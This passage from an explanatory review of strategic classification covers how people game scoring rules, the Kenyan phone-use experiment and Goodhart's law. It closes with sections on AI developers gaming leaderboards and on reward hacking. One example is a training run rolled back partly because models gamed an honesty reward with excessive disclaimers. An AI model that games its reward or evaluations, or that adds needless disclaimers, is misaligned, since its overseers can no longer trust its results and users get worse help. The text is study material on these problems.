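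In the model, agents can reach high levels honestly because promotion itself adds to skill, as when a teacher gives more attention to pupils in a higher class. Huang and colleagues place each cut-off where this boost replaces the skill that fades. Suppose each level adds 0.1 and 80 per cent of skill lasts. The cut-offs are then 0.5 apart. An agent who reaches the first one by real effort keeps 0.4, gains 0.1 and stays at 0.5 without further work. If the cut-offs were closer together, agents could game their way up and let the promotion supply the skill afterwards.

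Such a ladder can provably lead agents to any level of skill without gaming, provided the rewards are large enough and gaming costs enough, which here means about 48 per cent as much as improving. Without the boost from promotion, a ladder can sustain skill only up to a limit. The boost seems more plausible for a pupil than for a borrower, since a larger loan does not make someone better at repaying.

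The design also performs much worse when the principal overestimates retention than when it underestimates it. In simulations that took agents' starting skill from American credit scores, a principal that overestimated retention by 10 per cent lost 82 per cent of its objective, and every agent ended up gaming. Underestimating retention by 10 per cent reduced the objective by only 0.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic assumptions about how much agents retain, how patient they are and how easily they can improve.

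### Cut-offs when the effort is real

In Hardt and colleagues' game, a principal raises its cut-off to keep out people who only look qualified. If effort makes people better qualified, the cut-off need not rise as far. Suppose a lender scores savings from 0 to 1. Borrowers below 0.4 always default and those above 0.6 always repay. Between those scores, repayment depends on circumstances the lender cannot see, and the chance of repaying passes one half at 0.5. All borrowers are willing to raise their score by up to 0.2 to get a loan.

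A lender that ignored these responses would set the cut-off at 0.5. Borrowers who started between 0.3 and 0.5 would then save just enough to reach it, and half of them would default. The cut-off that guards against pure gaming is 0.7, but it shuts out some borrowers who start between 0.4 and 0.5 and would have repaid. At 0.6 the lender makes no mistakes, because everyone who starts at 0.4 or above reaches a level where they are certain to repay, and no one who starts below 0.4 gets a loan.

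*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* states that, with one feature, the most accurate cut-off always lies between the other two. It does in this example, but the claim appears too general. If the chance of repaying barely rose between 0.5 and 0.7 and then climbed to near certainty at 0.9, and borrowers were spread evenly, a cut-off of 0.9 would make fewer mistakes than 0.7. The paper also assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes in past data still holds after people change their features, which would mean that buying unread books improves a child's schooling. Under this assumption, the principal doesn't have to sort features into causal and non-causal ones, but the assumption excludes the problem that Miller and colleagues identified.

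*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule using only causal features can classify everyone correctly if hidden circumstances matter only within a limited range and people are willing to move far enough to leave that range. The rule also stays accurate if people become willing to do more. In the savings example, borrowers willing to add 0.3 instead of 0.2 would still all repay after reaching 0.6. If the lender also rewarded a feature that merely correlates with repayment, such as education in the paper's example, some borrowers could qualify without becoming more likely to repay.

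When hidden circumstances matter everywhere, a causal rule makes errors because it discards information that the other features carry. Góis and colleagues show that its expected loss still stays within a limit however people respond, while the loss of a rule that uses every feature may not. This argument is about accuracy, though, and the restaurant guide would still get better cooking by counting reviews.

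Borrowers may not welcome the higher cut-off, since someone with savings of 0.45 whose circumstances were already good enough to repay must now save another 0.15. Góis and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, if people care only about being accepted and the effort it takes, they are worse off on average when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. This can reverse if being wrongly accepted hurts them later, as when a family defaults on a mortgage and loses its home. In one of the paper's examples, people gain overall even though the later harm from a wrongful acceptance is smaller than the initial benefit of being accepted.

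## Measuring how people actually respond

The best rule for any of the principal's goals depends on how far people change each feature, which most of the results so far have taken from a formula. Testing the formula requires real people, a real reward and a rule that varies at random. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight report an experiment in Kenya that had all three. They added further results in a new appendix (2026). To their knowledge, no one had previously built a rule that anticipates gaming, used it on real people and measured how well it worked.

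### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Digital lenders in Kenya score loan applicants by how they use their phones, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limit. Financial regulations prevented researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded people's phone use and paid them based on it. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app tracked more than 1,000 features, including texts sent, calls received and battery level.

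Participants had no incentive in their first week, which provided a baseline. In each later week of the first phase, the researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to no incentive and offered the rest a payment tied to one behaviour. A typical offer was 3 Kenyan shillings, or about 3 US cents, for each text sent after 6 p.m. The researchers also randomized the rate. When it was negative, the participant started with a fixed sum and lost part of it with each call or text. Each offer was a scoring rule with a weight on a single feature, so the responses showed how easily people could change that feature.

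If changing a feature by d costs ½cd², the best response to a weight of θ is a change of θ/c, so w from earlier equals 1/c. The table lists some of the estimated costs and the weekly change each implies for a person of typical ability who earns one extra cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
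| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost 0 |

People could change their texts more easily than their calls, and what they sent more easily than what they received. Complex features, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. The estimates for the features that appeared hardest to change are imprecise, because the estimation method pulls uncertain responses towards zero. For texts sent, a direct regression gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent of incentive, close to the 29 in the table, but with a standard error of 16.1.

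The experiment also tested two assumptions of the model. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as a quadratic cost implies, although people seemed to respond less to penalties, which the researchers rarely used. When a behaviour was easier to change on average, the ease of changing it also varied more between people, in nearly constant proportion. The researchers could therefore describe each person's gaming ability by a single number, γ, and write w as γ/c. People who called their technical skills advanced found gaming about 9 per cent easier than others did, but most of the variation was not linked to any such observable trait. A person at the 90th percentile of ability found gaming twice as easy as one at the 10th.

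The data were much less informative about how paying for one behaviour affects another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to call them. But 94.5 per cent of the estimated cross-effects were not statistically significant, so the researchers set them all to zero. The experiment therefore did not measure the kind of link that mattered in the classroom example, where studying raised two marks at once.

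### Building the costs into the regression

The method turns these responses into a scoring rule in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's baseline features, b, from the weeks without incentives.
2. Estimate the cost of changing each feature, using the fact that the random payments are unrelated to anything else that changed that week.
3. Estimate how gaming ability varies, from how much more or less each person moved than the average costs predict.
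4. Choose the weights that best predict the outcome from the features people would have after responding to those weights.

The last step minimises the average of

(y − α − θᵀ(b + Gθ))²

over everyone in the data, where α is the intercept. Since the principal will not know a new person's gaming ability, the calculation also averages over many random draws of γ, each of which gives a different G. This is the committed rule described in an earlier section, with a measured response in place of an assumed one. The naive rule leaves out Gθ. Both rules include a LASSO penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and removes weak features. The researchers set it so that no rule used more than three features, because participants had to read the rules on small screens.

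To predict income, the naive rule subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received and 0.63 cents for each call made. The robust rule cut the penalty to 0.11 cents for texts sent, the easiest feature to change, and replaced texts received, the next easiest, with a penalty of 0.12 cents on evening texts. It added 0.54 cents for each call.

### Testing the rules on people

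In the second phase, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were high earners. Other offers rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The researchers randomly assigned each person a naive or a robust rule and decided at random whether to reveal it. Those who could see the rule got its formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what different amounts of calling and texting would earn. The others learned only which characteristic the app would guess.

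Payments rose smoothly with the prediction. The error in the table is the root mean squared difference, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristic.

| | Naive, hidden | Naive, published | Robust, hidden | Robust, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| All outcomes | 3.78 | 4.64 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

When people could see the rules, the robust ones had 11 per cent less error than the naive ones across all outcomes, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), since each published rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

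The table also shows that publishing the naive rules raised the error by 23 per cent. If the principal switched to robust rules when publishing, the error rose by only 9.3 per cent. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier draft, put these increases at 17 and 6 per cent, so the exact figures seem to depend on the analysis, but the increase was smaller with robust rules in both versions.

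The 2026 appendix gives separate predictions for income, using the final cost estimates and slightly different rules. The model predicts that the naive rule's error would rise from 3.57 when hidden to 3.88 when published, and the robust rule's from 3.58 to 3.59. These figures are based on predicted responses, and the realised gain for income was smaller and uncertain.

The model predicted error accurately for the robust rules but greatly overestimated it for the naive ones. Over all outcomes, it predicted an error of 4.02 for the published robust rules, and the realised error was 4.13. For the naive rules, it predicted 7.78, and the realised error was 4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, even though it cannot predict exactly how much gaming they would attract.

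The published costs imply that a person of typical ability would gain only about 5 cents from gaming the naive income rule, far too little to cause the predicted rise in error. Nearly all of that rise must come from a few people whose estimated ability is many times higher. Such extreme values are hard to estimate, which may explain why the prediction is exaggerated.

A version of the model with no unexplained differences in ability predicted the errors of published rules no better than assuming that no one would respond. This result fits the earlier theory, in which a principal can correct its intercept if everyone games the rule equally but loses information if some people game it more than others.

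Two features of the experiment limit what a principal can infer from it. The researchers chose outcomes partly because the naive and robust rules differed on them. They added this criterion after registering their plan, and it probably favoured the robust rules. Phone use also predicted people's characteristics only weakly. For above-median intelligence, the naive rule's predicted error was $4.97 even without gaming, only slightly below the error of about $5.00 from paying everyone 500 shillings. The experiment therefore shows that a robust rule can limit the damage from gaming, but it does not show that phone data make a good score.

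The calls and texts could not change a person's income or intelligence, so all of the response was gaming. The experiment doesn't test any of the rules meant to produce real improvement.

### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

Few principals can run a 27-week experiment before publishing a rule. The researchers therefore asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess the results. In a typical question, they told respondents that people normally sent 55 texts a week and asked how many those people would send if paid 2 cents per text.

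The correlation between the survey costs and the experimental costs was only 0.30. Respondents correctly judged that sending texts was easy to increase, but they thought receiving texts was about as hard to increase as making calls. They also greatly underestimated the differences between behaviours. Across seven behaviours in the appendix, the highest survey cost was about 1.5 times the lowest, while the highest experimental cost was about 100 times the lowest. One reason may be the averaging, which gives an enormous cost to any respondent who expects no change.

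Even these poor estimates could be useful. The researchers built scoring rules from the costs estimated in the survey and used the experimental model to predict the rules' error once published. They compared these rules with ones that ignored every behaviour with a below-median cost.

| Rule | Predicted error, income | Predicted error, intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| Built from survey costs | 3.644 | 4.989 |
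| Naive, without the easier half of behaviours | 3.602 | 4.991 |
| Robust, from experimental costs | 3.591 | 4.975 |

For income, the survey achieved about 80 per cent of the predicted gain from the full experiment. Dropping the half of the behaviours that were easiest to change achieved 96 per cent, although the researchers needed the experiment to identify them. Neither method helped with intelligence, where manipulation could do little harm to the naive rule. For some outcomes, a principal that can only rank its features by how easily people can change them may therefore still get most of the benefit.

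Refitting is the usual alternative to measuring costs. In simulations using the Kenyan estimates, repeated refitting came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, the final error was larger than before any refitting.

### Misjudging the rule

The Kenyan participants who could not see the rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the hidden rules, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. When participants could see the rule, that share was about a quarter. Most of these estimates are imprecise, so some of the wrong directions are probably due to chance, but publishing the rule clearly changed what people did.

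Even people who know the rule may misjudge its weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran user studies, and the results support the idea that people respond to distorted versions of the weights. In their model, described earlier, such mistakes can either help or harm the principal.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and both features are equally easy to change. A rational agent puts 0.8 units of effort into the first feature and 0.2 into the second. If the agent instead treats the weights as 0.6 and 0.4, its gain after subtracting effort falls only from 0.34 to 0.30, so it has little reason to notice the mistake. But the improvement in the real outcome falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, if only the first feature affects that outcome, and doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, if only the second does.

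A mistake that everyone shares doesn't necessarily make the score less accurate. But if people misread the weights in different ways, their features become noisier, just as they do when people differ in ability.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, model the mistakes using prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make choices under risk. They change the standard response in three ways:

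- People weigh losses, including effort, more heavily than gains, by a factor of 2.25 in the paper's main setting.
- People judge their prospects against a rough sense of where they stand, which the model rounds to steps such as fifths.
- People exaggerate small chances of acceptance and underrate large ones. With the paper's main setting, a 5 per cent chance feels like 11 per cent and an 80 per cent chance like 68.

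The extra weight on effort matters little for a linear score if the principal has measured responses directly. Someone who feels effort 2.25 times as strongly changes each feature by 44 per cent as much, and an experiment like the Kenyan one would record a smaller w. The extra weight can do more harm if the principal has estimated responses from the financial cost of effort.

Cut-offs are more sensitive. In the earlier example, an agent would raise its feature by up to 1.41 to win a prize worth 1. If effort feels 2.25 times as burdensome, the limit falls to 0.94. Suppose a principal wants to accept everyone with a baseline of at least 10 and sets the cut-off at 11.41 to allow for rational gaming. People who start between 10 and 10.47 are qualified, but they now give up and are rejected. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. The opposite mistake, under-defence, occurs when people raise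 their features more than the principal expected, for example because they fear rejection.

They tested their method on public datasets with simulated agents. On credit data, a standard rule built for rational agents classified 76.1 per cent of rational agents correctly, but only 69.5 per cent of biased ones. The rule built from prospect theory classified 77.0 per cent of rational agents and 82.4 per cent of biased ones correctly. On income data, however, this rule did about three points worse than the standard rule when agents were rational.

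The simulation used the same biases the new rule was designed for, so these figures show how much a principal could gain if prospect theory describes its applicants, but not whether it does. A principal would need to estimate the biases before relying on the method, and Lv and colleagues explain how to do this from records of people's features before and after they respond.

People may also copy what worked for others instead of calculating a response. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who gradually switch to whichever strategies have done well. Lenders choose between low, medium and high cut-offs, while unqualified borrowers either fake their information with little effort or improve with more effort. In this model, faking can prevail when lenders retrain faster. Better detection of faking, or advice to rejected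 applicants on how to improve, can lead to more real improvement. The model is purely theoretical, but it gives a reason to keep measuring after people have had time to learn from one another.

### Language models as advisers

Some applicants now ask a chatbot how to improve their chances. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compared the advice of three OpenAI models with the theoretical best response, using public data on hiring, personal income, law school, loans and public assistance, with 1,000 simulated applicants in each setting. The researchers described the task and the applicant to the models, but not the scoring rule, and asked how much effort the applicant should put into each feature. They assumed that every applicant followed the advice exactly.

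The table gives the average rise in the score, which ran from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

An adviser's recommendation can raise the score more than the best response does, because the best response maximises the score minus a penalty for effort. Xie and colleagues note that the language models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth.

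Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model reasonably approximates the behavior of people who follow such advice. This seems fair for law school and public assistance, but not for loans, where the advice hardly raised the score. The fitted loan rule had some odd weights, so the best response was to take out more real-estate loans and report a lower income. GPT-5 instead advised applicants to reduce their debts and earn more. Xie and colleagues also measured qualification with a more complex model that the lender did not use. By that measure, GPT-5's advice raised applicants' qualification by 0.092, compared with only 0.025 for the best response.

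The advice also varied between applicants, while the best-response formula gave everyone the same effort. In hiring, the formula put almost all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-5 divided it mainly between computer skills and education. But the language models did not always spread effort more evenly than the formula. For law school, GPT-5 put nearly all the effort into the admission test, while the formula put about a third into college grades. If applicants followed such varied advice, their features would change by different amounts even if they were equally able to change them, which would make the score less accurate.

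A study of this kind can show a principal what advice its applicants are likely to get and whether a chatbot can guess a hidden rule. It is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a new language model comes out. It cannot show how hard the features are to change, because Xie and colleagues chose the difficulty values themselves. It also cannot show whether people would follow the advice, get tired, or lack the money to act on it. The Kenyan experiment suggests that these differences between people matter most for accuracy.

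### Evidence from existing programmes

Governments in poorer countries often cannot observe income, so they use a list of household characteristics to decide who gets help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) summarise two studies of how people respond in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

In Colombia, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied a programme whose eligibility rule became known to local officials. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and even borrowing children. The figure shows that gaming can be expensive, but a principal can't tell from it how much each household's data would change in response to a given weight. The case also shows that someone other than the person being scored may change the data.

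In a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to the census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. The figure reflects a change in what people reported, not in what they owned, and the paper's title refers to the "(lack of) Distortionary Effects". Changing an answer takes much less effort than selling a television, so a principal that relies on self-reports should expect a larger response than one that can check them.

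Averages can also hide a few very capable people. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who targeted a digital lender. The lender had not published its rule, so he studied its decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

Gains from retaking a test are harder to interpret. Harris and colleagues checked their simulation against the average gain of 46 SAT points between first and second attempts, but that gain doesn't measure how students respond when colleges put more weight on the test. Students choose whether to retake it, those who had an unlucky first attempt would tend to improve anyway, and some of the gain may reflect real learning. Measuring the response would require comparing similar students who faced different admissions rules.

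### What to measure first

A principal preparing to publish a rule could collect its evidence in this order:

1. **Record the baseline.** Measure the features before anyone has a reason to change them, and if possible more than once per person. If a rule is already in use, the principal can estimate the baseline by subtracting the predicted response, but any error in the model of behaviour then carries over into the estimate.
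2. **Find out whether changing each feature changes the outcome.** Randomly vary the weights and compare average outcomes, as the earlier section on recovering the true coefficients explains. If the answer is yes, a rule designed to resist gaming may discourage real improvement.
3. **Rank the features by how easily people can change them.** Reward one feature at a time. The Kenyan costs differed so much that a rough estimate is enough to separate the easiest features from the hardest.
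4. **Measure how responses vary between people.** Check whether those who respond most also have unusually high or low outcomes, and look at the largest responses as well as the average.
5. **Test the finished rule on a small group.** Publish it exactly as everyone will later see it, then compare the predicted error with the real one.

Estimating interactions between features can be left until later, except where one activity clearly affects several features. The researchers in Kenya could not estimate most interactions even with nearly 8,000 weekly observations from offers that each targeted a single behaviour.

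A lender that sees each applicant only once can still carry out the third step. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this by keeping only one week per person, chosen at random from the weeks with an incentive. The estimated costs, averaged over many repetitions, almost exactly matched those from the full data. But the estimated effect of technical skill on gaming ability varied greatly between repetitions, so the fourth step needs more people or repeated observations.

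Treating gaming as improvement, or the reverse, is probably the most harmful mistake, because it can lead the principal to reward the wrong feature. The next most harmful is missing a link between ability and outcomes. In another simulation in the appendix, the same regression rule had a squared error of 20 when people with high outcomes found gaming easier, and 80 when they found it harder. A rule that accounted for the link reduced these errors to 10 and 29.

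If people generally respond less than the formula predicts, a linear score suffers much less than a cut-off does, because the principal can measure the smaller response and adjust. With a cut-off, the weaker response can shut out qualified people, so a principal that uses one should also measure how many applicants just below the line give up.

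## Goodhart's law and the scoring of AI systems

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. A central bank may notice that one economic quantity reliably moves with another, and try to control the second by controlling the first. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities.

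The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes, possibly before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily decisions rely on a social indicator, the more likely people are to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In his example, school achievement test scores indicate what pupils have learned in general under ordinary teaching. Once the scores become the goal, they lose that value and the teaching suffers. A measure can also lose its value without any damage to the process, as in the earlier example of the unread books.

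### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can break its relationship to the goal.

The regressional variant can occur without gaming. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scorers also selects for lucky errors. When the goal and the error have the same variance, someone who scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to correct because one can allow for the error in advance. OLS allows for it by shrinking a coefficient, as in Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming.

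In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the harm the error does depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates are mistakenly scored 10 points too high, the rest are scored correctly, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The top 1,000 scorers average 1.74 above the mean in true quality, but the top 10 are the 10 mistakes, who are no better than candidates picked at random.

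In the extremal variant, the measure reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Linear strategic regression excludes this variant because it gives each feature the same true coefficient at every value, so in the model the fiftieth hour of test practice helps as much as the first.

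The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and the action changes the relationship. A company that uses wind-speed records to place its windmills may find that many windmills together slow the wind.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Strategic regression formalises this effect. Hunting and breeding both raise the number of dead cobras, but only hunting reduces the number of wild ones. The model leaves out adversaries who have their own reasons to corrupt a measure whether or not it rewards them, which is the case Manheim and Garrabrant link most closely to Campbell's law.

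Their categories describe how a measure fails but not how badly. Strategic regression predicts the size and direction of the failure, since the score rises by θᵀGθ and the outcome by θ*ᵀGθ. It also shows that Strathern's wording is too strong, because a published measure stays just as informative if every agent changes its features by the same amount, and agents' responses can even improve the estimates. If the weights equal the true coefficients, outcomes rise by as much as scores.

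### Why weak incentives can be best

A measure may omit some work entirely. Holmström and Milgrom proved in their 1991 model that agents then shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. This happens when the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on another, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. The quadratic cost in earlier sections has no such link between activities, so modeling this shift requires an extra term.

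Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into test material and a₂ into pupils' curiosity, which no test measures. The cost is ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ½a₁a₂, where the last term makes each task harder when the teacher is busy with the other. A unit of either is worth 1 to the school. The teacher cares enough about the pupils to value each unit at 0.5 without any reward, and the school can add a bonus of θ for each unit of test material. The teacher's best response satisfies

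a₁ + ½a₂ = 0.5 + θ and a₂ + ½a₁ = 0.5.

The table gives the value of the teacher's work minus the cost of effort, first when the two tasks are equally valuable and then when curiosity is worth 2.

| Bonus | Test material | Curiosity | Net gain, equal value | Net gain, curiosity worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

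A bonus of 0.5 makes the teacher value test material at its full worth, and it would be the best bonus if the tasks did not compete. Because they do compete, the teacher stops all work on curiosity, and the school does better with a bonus of 0.25. If curiosity is worth 2, it is best to offer no bonus. Each extra unit of test material displaces half a unit of curiosity, which is worth just as much, so the bonus increases the teacher's effort without increasing the value of the work.

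The argument for weak incentives relies on the teacher doing some of the unmeasured work anyway. If the school could measure both tasks and pay 0.5 for each, the net gain with equal values would rise to 0.67.

### Developers competing on leaderboards

Companies that build language models compete on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, and on leaderboards that rank the results. This closely resembles strategic regression, because the companies deliberately choose how to respond and can spend money on a better model or on a better score. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models the situation as a Stackelberg game in which the designer of a benchmark chooses how to evaluate models, and competing developers then decide how much benchmark-specific training to do.

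*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The comparisons covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. A few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

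Choosing the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names and received scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, which increases the gain from choosing the best. The paper's simulations also show a gain, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

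The researchers also trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy's answers to Arena-style questions with those of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a third model as the judge. They then tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style questions | MMLU score |
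|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the Arena data doubled the win rate but didn't improve general knowledge. This shows how easily developers can raise the win rate, but it doesn't prove that the whole gain came from gaming, since a model can learn to give more helpful answers without learning more facts. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

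Developers had unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7 per cent. In strategic regression terms, developers differ in w, which makes a score less informative. An evaluator can reduce the difference by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test, a method called tune-before-test. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, this method leads to a unique equilibrium in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality.

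In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) followed 422 models from 59 organisations on the same site, by then called LM Arena, to see where developers direct their effort. In their theory, each developer has its own ability to turn investment into capabilities such as coding or creative writing, which plays much the same role as E does for an applicant. Among the 12 developers with enough releases to study, each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category in later releases. One would expect this if developers work on whatever will gain them most. Raman and colleagues caution that the data do not show that the leaderboard caused the improvement, and the ratings cannot separate better models from better preparation.

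They also found that the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. Smaller gaps leave more of the ranking to chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the resulting overstatement of the top score a winner's curse, and calculates that halving it takes about four times as many test tasks.

Calculating the smallest manipulation needed to game a benchmark can be hard, but that difficulty may offer little protection. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a benchmark's datasets as voters and training on a dataset as a form of election manipulation. No efficient algorithm can find the smallest manipulation in every case, yet the researchers calculated exactly how many datasets a developer would need to train on for particular benchmarks. Where people's votes determine the ranking, someone could also corrupt the votes, and *Leaderboard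 Hacking* (2026) found such rankings vulnerable to fairly simple attacks.

Users can respond by relying less on the scores. The computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough filters. This resembles the advice that a principal should put less weight on a feature that agents can manipulate.

### Models trained against a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score, called the reward, stands in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward without achieving that aim. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a training run that Anthropic rolled back in part because its models had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

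Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to this problem. A model's work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the model has a fixed budget of effort. It behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w,

where w here means the quality's value to the developer and r its weight in the evaluation, which is zero for an unmeasured quality. The number λ describes how far the model's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's aim. Wang and Huang prove that when λ is between 0 and 1, unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should, and the overall result is always worse than the best possible.

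Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each grows with the square root of the effort put into it, and the evaluation gives one its true weight and ignores the other. With λ = 0.5, the ignored quality gets 20 per cent of the effort instead of half, and total quality falls by 5 per cent. With λ = 0.9, it gets 1 per cent of the effort and total quality falls by 23 per cent.

Wang and Huang define a quality's distortion index as the model's weight on it divided by the developer's weight. They propose calculating the index before a model's release to predict how its behaviour will go wrong. For example, if an evaluation favours long answers and the developer prefers short ones, the model will write too much. The paper's claim that a measured quality gets too much effort only when its index is above 1 appears to be a mistake. In the example, the measured quality has an index of exactly 1 and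 still gets 80 per cent of the effort when λ = 0.5. With a fixed budget, only relative weights matter, so a developer should compare the indices with one another.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when models can use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Five tools form 10 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the interactions. The proof concerns only this share, and the resulting harm depends on how much the uncovered interactions matter.

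### Training in place of choice

An applicant reads a scoring rule and works out how to respond, but a model can learn to exploit a rule without being given it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour happens to earn a reward. Training cannot reinforce a shortcut the model never tries, however high the reward would be, so the best-response formula describes at most where training may lead. A trained model may also repeat a learned shortcut when no one is rewarding it, whereas an applicant can stop preparing once the test is over.

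A model also has no natural equivalent of tiredness or tuition fees. The closest substitute is a penalty that developers often add for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, and the reward adds θ for each word. Under a standard penalty of strength β, making answers longer by an average of d words costs βd²/(2σ²), so the best change is

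d = (σ²/β)θ.

This has the same form as the earlier response wθ. With σ = 100, θ = 0.01 and β = 1, answers grow by 100 words, and halving the penalty doubles the growth. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) similarly treats the language model as the agent in a Stackelberg game and limits its best response with an entropy term. The similarity to wθ is only mathematical, because the developer sets β and can change it at any time, whereas a university cannot decide how hard its applicants find studying.

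The baseline is also less stable. A developer can compare a model before and after training, but the next round starts from behaviour that earlier rewards have already shaped. However, a developer can lower λ by training the model to pursue the intended aim more closely, whereas a lender has no such influence over what its borrowers want.

### How often models game their tests

In 2022, reward hacking still mostly meant optimising a flawed measure too hard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models of the time too weak to manipulate a measure actively, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. Researchers now test directly for such manipulation.

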